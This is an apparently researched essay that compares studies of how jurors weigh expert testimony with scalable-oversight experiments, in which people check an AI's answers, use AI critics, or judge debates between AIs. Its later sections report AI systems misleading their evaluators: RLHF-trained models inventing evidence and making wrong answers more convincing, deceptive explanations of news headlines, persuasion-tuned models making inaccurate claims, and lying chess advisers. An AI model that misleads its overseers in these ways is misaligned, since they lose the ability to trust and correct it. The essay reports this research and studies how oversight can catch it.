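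Who reveals the flaw could also matter. In cross-examination, an expert may have to admit that his own study had no control group, and jurors have good reason to believe an admission that damages his side. An opposing expert's criticism comes from another paid witness. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that opposing experts made jurors think of experts as hired guns and of the scientific community as divided, and that these thoughts accounted for the general scepticism. But none of the experiments in the table presented the same criticism in both ways, so they can't show that cross-examination is the better method.

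Opposing experts may help jurors more if they explain why a flaw matters, since the objection that a study "had no control group" is useful only to someone who knows what a control group is for. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three studies and again found that a traditional opposing expert increased scepticism of all the expert testimony. But the Association for Psychological Science describes a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and show how each one undermined the conclusion. This did help jurors judge the research.

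Two experiments on forensic evidence also had more encouraging results when flaws were exposed. In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015), 155 mock jurors received testimony that overstated what a hair comparison could prove. An opposing expert helped them understand the limits of the evidence, but instructions from the judge did not. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after a lawyer questioned him about his subjective judgement and his exposure to potentially biasing information. Lower trust is the right response to bad evidence, but a generally suspicious juror would respond in the same way.

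### Six jurors discuss two experts

Jurors in real trials talk to one another before they decide, and people solving logic puzzles often benefit from discussion. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, studied whether discussion also helps jurors judge scientific testimony. They put 192 students into 32 juries of six. They aimed to give each jury three members who enjoyed thinking hard about problems and three who didn't, based on a questionnaire the students had filled in weeks before.

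The students listened to an audio recording of a civil trial in which a man claimed that exposure to PCBs at work had given him colon cancer. One expert presented a study that found a link between PCBs and cancer in rats, and the other presented a study that found none. The stronger study, unlike the weaker one, had a control group, gave the rats PCBs in a more realistic way, and had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers gave the experts similar credentials and fees, and varied which side had the stronger study and which actor played which expert.

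In every trial, the lawyers attacked both experts over their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. For half the juries, they also used cross-examination to point out the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors then gave a private verdict, deliberated for up to half an hour, and gave another private verdict. The table shows how credible they found the experts on a scale from 1 to 6.

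| | Stronger expert, before discussion | Weaker expert, before discussion | Stronger expert, after discussion | Weaker expert, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism of the research | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Criticism of the weaker study | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Before discussion, jurors who had heard the criticism found the two experts about equally credible. After discussion, they rated the stronger expert 1.55 points higher than the weaker one. Among jurors who had not heard the criticism, the difference after discussion was 0.40 points. The criticism seems to have given jurors something useful to discuss. Those who heard it raised their rating of the stronger expert, so it did not make them distrust both experts.

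The private verdicts give weaker support. Salerno and colleagues combined each verdict with the juror's confidence in it on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). The average rose by about 1.2 points after discussion in both groups, from 16.3 to 17.5 among jurors who had heard the criticism and from 15.3 to 16.5 among the others. In the statistical model, which takes thinking style into account, discussion clearly helped only the jurors who had heard the criticism. Among the others, discussion seemed to make those who disliked hard thinking less accurate, though this could have been due to chance.

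The jurors mostly focused on the evidence, as they are supposed to, although critics sometimes accuse juries of judging the witness instead. Of their 1,642 comments about the experts, 80% were about the research and only 14% were about such things as credentials, pay or manner of speaking.

Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the stronger study supported. About 20% (six or seven juries) failed to agree within the half hour, so 12 or 13 must have agreed on the opposite verdict. Half of the juries had heard no criticism of the research, but this is still a poor result for groups that talked mostly about the evidence. It is also odd, because the jurors' private verdicts leaned toward the better-supported verdict on average. Some jurors may have gone along with a group verdict they doubted.

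The "wrong" verdicts may also not all have been mistakes. The trial made it clear that the company had exposed the man to PCBs, but a jury could accept a good study showing that PCBs cause cancer in rats and still doubt that they probably caused his cancer.

Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to the experts' credentials, pay and similar matters were somewhat more likely to reach the better-supported verdict. Among juries that had heard the criticism, this was true of comments by jurors who already favoured that verdict, and other jurors found those jurors more persuasive when they made such comments. A juror who couldn't follow an argument about control groups may have responded to the point that the other expert was motivated by money. The overall result was barely statistically significant, and nobody assigned jurors to make these comments, so something else about the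 juries could explain it. Such comments would presumably also help jurors who were wrong, although they did not do so here.

Nobody in this trial criticized the stronger study's methods, so jurors who believed every criticism they heard would have been as likely to move towards the right expert as jurors who understood the criticism. Austin raises a similar objection to a smaller, earlier mock trial with 55 students, summarized in the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021). In a harder test, a lawyer would also attack the good study, for example by complaining that rats are not people or that the study used only one breed. Lawyers seem to question sound designs as often as flawed ones, so jurors in real trials probably face this harder test quite often.

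### Credentials, experience and certainty

In Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's study, credentials swayed mock jurors only when the testimony was highly complex. Salerno and colleagues describe related research in which complicated language made mock jurors less likely to recognize flaws in the evidence and more likely to consider things like an expert's fees. Salerno and colleagues' own mock trial could not test these effects of complexity, because both experts had similar credentials and spoke at about the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old. Credentials were still the most common subject of the jurors' comments about the experts as people.

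More recent work suggests that an expert's level of education matters less than how satisfying jurors find the explanation. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three mock jury studies with 1,853 people, in which an expert with either a bachelor's degree or a doctorate explained evidence based on traces of DNA left by touch. The expert's education had no consistent effect on verdicts. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying saw the expert as more knowledgeable, and were then more likely to give the verdict the testimony supported.

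Gittings and colleagues advise lawyers to hire experts who communicate well, which is sensible for winning a case, but a satisfying explanation can be wrong. In the third study, they varied the expert's confidence, clarity and fluency. These qualities are closer to the smooth delivery that makes students overestimate what they have learned than to any sign of good science. None of the three studies compared sound science with flawed science, so they don't show whether jurors would have found a flawed explanation less satisfying.

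Jurors also pay attention to an expert's experience and certainty. In *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016), 876 people in the Phoenix area watched a trial video and then deliberated in groups of six to eight. In one case an expert matched a bite mark to the defendant, and in the other a fingerprint. The evidence seemed more credible when the expert was experienced. Whether scientists had ever tested the method made no overall difference in either of the two experiments that varied it, even after deliberation. Schweitzer considers jurors' reliance on experience the most worrying result, because there is no evidence that more experienced forensic examiners are more accurate.

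In another of the experiments, individual jurors were more than three times as likely to vote guilty when the expert said that the defendant was definitely the source of the mark as when the expert said only that the mark was "consistent with" the defendant. This is reasonable if the expert's certainty is justified, since "definitely" is a much stronger claim. The jurors' mistake, if they made one, was to treat certainty as evidence of accuracy. Deliberation helped somewhat. Forensic evidence in the defendant's favour had little effect on jurors before they deliberated, but afterwards it mattered almost as much as the expert's certainty.

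Jurors' response to an expert's admission of weakness also depended on their prior beliefs. When the expert conceded that such identifications can be mistaken, jurors became less confident in the bite mark but slightly more confident in the fingerprint. Perhaps those who already trusted fingerprints took the concession as a sign of honesty.

### Written summaries and student jurors

Many of these experiments replaced days of testimony with a few pages or a short recording. McAuliff and Duckworth's jurors read a 16-page summary, alone and without a time limit. Real jurors have to follow speech at the witness's pace and usually can't go back over it, so the summary might have made flaws easier to find. But a summary also leaves out much that could help a real juror, such as the witness's hesitation or a chart on a screen. One experiment presented testimony about eyewitnesses both in writing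 and on video, and found no clear difference in the testimony's effect on jurors. That is reassuring, but the testimony was not about a flawed study.

The use of students as mock jurors is a particular concern in the studies with encouraging results. Austin notes that psychology students may have learned about control groups in class, so the success of the longer cross-examination might not extend to other people. Salerno and colleagues also used students, with an average age of 19, although they cite research that found little difference between student and other mock jurors in most studies. The failures are harder to explain by the choice of participants. McAuliff and his colleagues twice tested adults eligible for jury service. Schweitzer's participants came from the local population and watched realistic videos of 35 to 40 minutes, but they still overlooked whether scientists had tested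 the method.

People's ratings of research are a poor guide to their verdicts. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave people short criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that favoured the defendant. Some of the studies had about 10 participants and others about 1,000. In one group of laypeople, average confidence in the findings was 53 out of 100 for the small studies and 68 for the large ones, but the size of the study did not affect how guilty they thought the defendant was. The difference in confidence was even larger among people with doctorates, and their judgements of guilt did not clearly change either.

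Jurors can sometimes reasonably set aside the quality of the research when reaching a verdict. A large study may show that leading questions distort memory in general, but a juror still has to decide whether they distorted this witness's memory. The defence expert in McAuliff and Duckworth's study gave the same kind of indirect evidence. But the PCB trial depended almost entirely on the two rat studies, so a juror who understood which was better had much more reason to base the verdict on that.

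Mock jurors also know that no one will go to prison or lose money because of their decision. Real jurors may try harder, but someone who has never learned what a confound is can't learn it just by trying harder.

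## Experiments in which people check one AI's answer

Someone checking an AI system's answer can question the system for as long as they like and look up its claims, whereas a juror can't interrupt a trial to ask what a confound is. Experimenters have tested how much questioning and looking things up help by giving people questions with known answers and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and their answers are then checked against the experts' answers.

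One group answered 100 exam questions, many of them specialized, from a collection called MMLU. Another group answered 100 questions from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Every question had four options, and participants could chat with a model from Anthropic that often made mistakes. They also answered a separate set of 100 questions without the model.

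| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI, best of several methods | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

The participants described several ways of testing the AI. Some asked it for individual facts before showing it the question. Others cleared the conversation and asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, to see whether its answers were consistent. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

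The table covers only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the AI. Excluding them makes sense in a study of people who know less than their adviser, but the researchers acknowledge that it also makes it harder to see cases where the AI's help is useless. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. This probably didn't matter much, since accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves of the task. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was larger than the rise in accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54% to 80% with the AI's help, and participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

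### Knowing the answer or judging the argument

The participants could have got their exam score without judging any arguments. Suppose they knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed the rest, with a one in four chance of being right each time. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead accepted the AI's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score 43 + (0.57 × 57) = 75%. This is close to their actual score partly by luck, because the AI was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, and people scored 77%.

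Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original conversations. On the exam questions, people sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the AI were what helped, one might expect people to be more accurate after longer conversations.

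But people also ask more about questions they find difficult, and they get more of those wrong, so long conversations could help and still end in more mistakes. The reanalysis shows that the exam result can be explained without skilled evaluation, but it doesn't rule out that some took place. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories, where people couldn't know the answers in advance but could check the AI's claims against the text. The stories are therefore better evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes, at least when the text they have contains the proof.

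Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer. Each of 192 people discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly. After about seven minutes per question, people were right 71% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by adopting the AI's original answers.

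In the extended version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues, the AI's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people still reached the right answer in 72 of them (38%). The overall score implies that people were right about 82% of the time when the AI had been right. This gives a discrimination score of (1 + 0.82 − 0.62) / 2 = 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

In 20 of the 72 cases, however, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to check an unreliable adviser, but it would work less well on an AI that was consistently wrong or good at lying.

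### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the main experiment, people had more time and could use other sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain and paid them $17.50 per question to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they were told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a third estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

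Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, participants had to pick the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed by one word. GPT-4 said one word meant crying and the other screaming, and its first two suggestions were to look up those words.

The group with this guidance got 73% of the questions right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every AI answer unread would have gotten slightly more questions right and saved about 16 hours of research.

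People could get these scores and still have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rejected four of the 12 wrong answers and five of the 36 right ones would also get 73% (36 + 4 − 5 = 35 of the 48 questions).

The participants' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. After their research, participants had moved towards GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong. In the preliminary experiment, someone who started at 50% would typically have ended at about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. In the main experiment, people with the guidance moved just as far towards wrong answers as people without it, but less far towards right ones, so the guidance seems to have made them more doubtful only when GPT-4 was right.

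Part of the problem was the guidance. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every question had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no good way to tell which suggestions were useful. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were useful.

Payment may also have affected the results. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the guidance did slightly worse than people without it. In the second, Recchia and colleagues added a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed some of the instructions, and the difference disappeared. Neither group in that wave scored above 75%.

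Another 10 people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also got 73% right. Research alone, GPT-4 alone and the two together therefore all gave nearly the same accuracy. Two of the 10 scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to estimate reliably how common such high scorers are.

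Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 (cited by Recchia and colleagues) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Adding people usually lowered performance when the AI was better, but people who were better than the AI usually gained from its help.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Even when GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants were on average more confident in it after 20 minutes of research than just after reading it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight.

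The participants' explanations support this. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One person who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Others checked individual claims and became more confident when these turned out to be true. But checking individual claims would not reveal the mistake in an answer that states the hearsay rule correctly, lists real exceptions, and then applies the wrong one.

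Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so it can be reasonable to become more confident. Suppose people who research answers find a contradiction for 30% of wrong ones and, through misunderstandings, for 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 80% after finding no contradiction and fall to 33% after finding one. A careful researcher will therefore become more confident in most of the wrong answers, but the drops are large enough that average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, from 75% to 66%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people missed contradictions or treated finding none as stronger evidence than it was.

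Another possible explanation is that some of the web pages people found encouraged the same mistakes GPT-4 made, since it learned from text that included much of the web. In that case, their research was not an independent check. With only 12 wrong answers, a few misleading topics could have had a large effect.

The experiment also didn't test whether seeing GPT-4's answer first caused the bias. To find out, researchers could have some people look into the question before reading the answer and others after. Some earlier evidence suggests the order matters. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and AI worked together less well when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. One of Bowman's participants said that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

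Showing people arguments for both answers might also help. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation. These participants were not clearly more accurate overall than the others (73% compared with 69%), but they did better on questions where the AI's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

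### Training an AI on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training an AI on people's approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. Their evaluators had to decide whether answers were correct, unlike the ChatGPT users who clicked on what they liked.

Having a person rate every answer during training would be too slow, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and reward the AI for answers that this model scores highly. Wen and colleagues did this twice for questions about the QuALITY stories, once using people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and once using general preferences from a website where users compare two AI replies. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators,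 who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

Then 35 freelancers judged answers about the stories, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with 10 minutes for each program. After the AI was trained, they approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of its work, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often they approved work that was wrong.

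| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures include only questions the AI got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators also made more mistakes overall. Their error rate on programs, for example, rose from 31% to 46%, so they weren't making up for the extra false approvals by rejecting fewer good programs. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained AI and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't stopped trying.

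Before training, evaluators could often tell the AI was wrong because it argued for one option and then the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In an answer about academic publishing, it made up figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited these figures as a reason for agreeing.

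The trained AI's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier version's attempt.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the AI for being correct instead, it became more accurate, and people accepted its wrong answers much less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training itself. The exact rates may not apply to careful experts, because three minutes is far too little time to read a 5,000-word story, and the models were small even for 2024. But a developer who looked only at the approval rates under the imperfect reward would have thought the AI was improving.

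### False explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations written specifically to support a false verdict, whereas Wen and colleagues never told the AI to mislead anyone. Danry's team asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI labelled each one true or false. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

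A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points. So people gave weight to the reasons, though the label alone caused most of the change in belief.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This difference may overstate how much more persuasive lies are, because honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

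The researchers sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 labeled the headline true, with the explanation that the organization was launching a bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology". Even if the tour had been real, it would not have shown that the headline was true.

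People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was illogical, roughly enough to cancel what a deceptive explanation added to the effect of the label. For true headlines that the AI called false, illogical explanations were not clearly less effective than logical ones. People therefore seem to notice some bad reasoning, but not reliably. They also can't detect invented facts in a logical explanation by checking its logic.

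Participants who did better on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were no more resistant to the deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because some overestimated their knowledge.

Experimenters can also get the answers wrong. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included trivia as well as headlines. One of its examples labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results above come only from the headlines, but the mistake shows that experimenters can count a participant's good judgement as an error.

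### Conversations full of claims

People have more to evaluate in a conversation, which can contain dozens of claims, than in a single explanation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, studied conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Most participants talked with a model that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. The researchers then compared their agreement with the position, on a 100-point scale, with that of people who had not had such a conversation. They also used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

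Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the AI only to be as persuasive as it could. It also made some models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with others. The instruction lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

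Training could have a similar effect. For one set of models, Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When they combined the most persuasive settings, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them (30%) inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims per conversation, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

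False claims don't seem to have made these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade people more. Across all the experiments, models that made more claims were more persuasive, but having a larger share of false claims did not add to the effect. This also means that a developer could make an AI less truthful by training it to persuade, without anyone intending it to lie.

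The study measures persuasion rather than how well people evaluate arguments, because the participants weren't trying to spot errors and a political position has no right answer. It's reasonable to be moved by evidence, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and nobody could properly check 22 claims in that time. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later.

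### AI critics that help people find errors

Researchers have tried to help people check an AI's answer by having a second AI, or the same one, point out flaws in it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave AI-written criticisms to people looking for flaws in short summaries. People found more flaws with the criticisms than without them, and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

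Most of the criticisms people submitted drew on the AI's suggestions, and people edited only 15% of the suggestions they used. That could mean the suggestions were good or that people barely checked them. People with the AI's help also rated the summaries lower, which could reflect either better judgement or general scepticism.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI critic to find bugs in computer code. It caught more bugs than people the company paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. A critic that lists more possible problems will usually catch more real bugs, but it will also raise more false alarms, which can lead a reviewer to reject sound code. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. They must therefore have rejected some of the false criticisms, which fits the idea that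 judging whether a reported flaw is real is easier than finding one. Code is a favourable case, though, because a reviewer can often run it to see whether the bug is real.

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 suggested questions to look into but did not say what was wrong with its answer, so participants still had to find the flaw themselves. The suggestions also came from the model that had made the mistake. A critic that named the error might have helped more, but in surgery or contract law, participants would have found a false accusation harder to dismiss than in code.

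A critic also has to find the error before it can help. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which AI models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem from scratch. Experienced peer reviewers also often missed planted errors.

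## Experiments in which people judge a debate between two AIs

Someone who receives an AI critic's objection usually hears nothing from the other side, whereas the judge of a debate hears both. Carro and colleagues asked people which of two statements about the 1970s was correct. Slightly shortened, they were:

- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained the existing market.
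- The United States paid for research into supersonic passenger flight, but later concluded that it was not viable.

Two copies of one AI model each defended one of two statements in three short turns. One argued that the Concorde airliner began commercial flights in 1976, and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory because of sonic booms. The other argued that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. The experimenters counted the first copy's statement as true. The judges, who had agreed not to look anything up, read the exchange, chose a statement and said how confident they were.

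To find out whether the opponent makes a difference, experimenters need a comparison with only one speaker. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate an AI that defends false answers as skilfully as true ones, which is the worst result of training an AI on people's ratings. This also makes the comparison with debate fair, because one of the two sides in a debate is always wrong.

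### Stories the judge could not read

According to Carro and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about the QuALITY stories.

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories, but let only the debaters read them. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations that matched the story exactly. The judge could ask questions and chose when to end the debate. The researchers mostly used human debaters, many from New York University's student debating team, to get the strongest possible arguments.

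Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so reading more of it does not explain the judges' better results in debates. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

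People who argued for the wrong answer as consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in a third, the judge had stopped before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Making judges wait one more round would be an easy fix for stopping too early.

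When GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and its false arguments were easy to spot, so an opponent couldn't add much. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

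Judges were also overconfident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gave one answer 99% would score almost 0 if it was right and about −6.6 if it was wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, they would have scored higher by saying 50% and stopping, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time. The deduction for extra rounds explains some of this, and confident mistakes explain much of the rest.

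In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between AIs, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and two possible answers. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the system used the one that a model rated most persuasive.

In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. One would expect this if lies are harder to defend than to refute. For human judges, however, much of the benefit came from just hearing about the story. A single consultant who was wrong half the time raised their accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the consultant with two debaters raised it by another 10.

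### Checked quotations and gaps in skill

A debater in these experiments could quote selectively or misinterpret a passage, but could not pass off an invented line as a checked quotation. If one debater quoted a character saying "I'll stay" and left out the joke that followed, the other could quote the joke, and the judge would understand it immediately. The researchers had selected questions that everyone with the story and enough time had answered correctly, so the judges could have understood the text if they had been given it.

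A gap in skill differs from a gap in information. A juror could have both rat studies in full and still not know which was better, and an exact quotation from one of them would not explain what a confound is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the story themselves. This suggests that debaters helped partly by finding evidence, not only by making judges better at checking arguments.

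Chess players can differ in skill even though they all see the whole board, so nothing is hidden from the weaker player. *Deception Chess* describes the first of two games, played in 2023, in which a weak player, Alex, took advice from three stronger ones. One adviser was honest and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. Alex beat a chess program, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to win Alex's trust, and the program played so badly that he never got to take advantage of that trust. He had also made up a warning that Alex's queen might get trapped, but the danger turned out to be real, and the warning saved Alex from a serious mistake.

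Alex said judging the suggested moves was much easier than finding good ones. But in the second game, a less experienced player with stronger advisers lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to take a piece and lost his queen, although the honest adviser had called the move a terrible blunder. Afterwards he correctly named both liars, though someone had to tell him there were two. The organizer ran only these two games, which are far too few to show how often people can use advice they can't fully check, but they do show that picking good advice and picking the honest adviser are separate tasks.

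### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the hidden-story experiments had no reason to favour either answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. These participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted as the debaters or the consultant. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it.

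Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and went from 61% to 60% after consultancies. The results break down differently for the two groups:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. Among the mainstream judges, debate had a clear advantage, which came entirely from misleading fewer people who had started out right. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both procedures.

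Consultants were good at misleading people. Across both groups, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. That gives a discrimination score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

This was not a strong test of whether debate can overcome a firm belief, because mainstream and sceptical judges started with almost the same accuracy. Their general views about the pandemic had little effect on their answers to these claims. Judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer provide a better test. A third of them changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

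### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues tested debates that had no hidden text or checked quotations. They wrote 10 questions on each of 10 scientific and technical topics that few people know well, including supercomputers, lab-grown embryo models and mirror-image molecules. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each could write up to 100 words per turn. Participants first gave their general view of the topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general views roughly equal.

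They report 507 participants in five experiments, although the group sizes in the appendix add up to 493. The table shows how often people chose the right statement before the debate or consultancy and again afterwards, but before any discussion with others.

| What people did | Number of people | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
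| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
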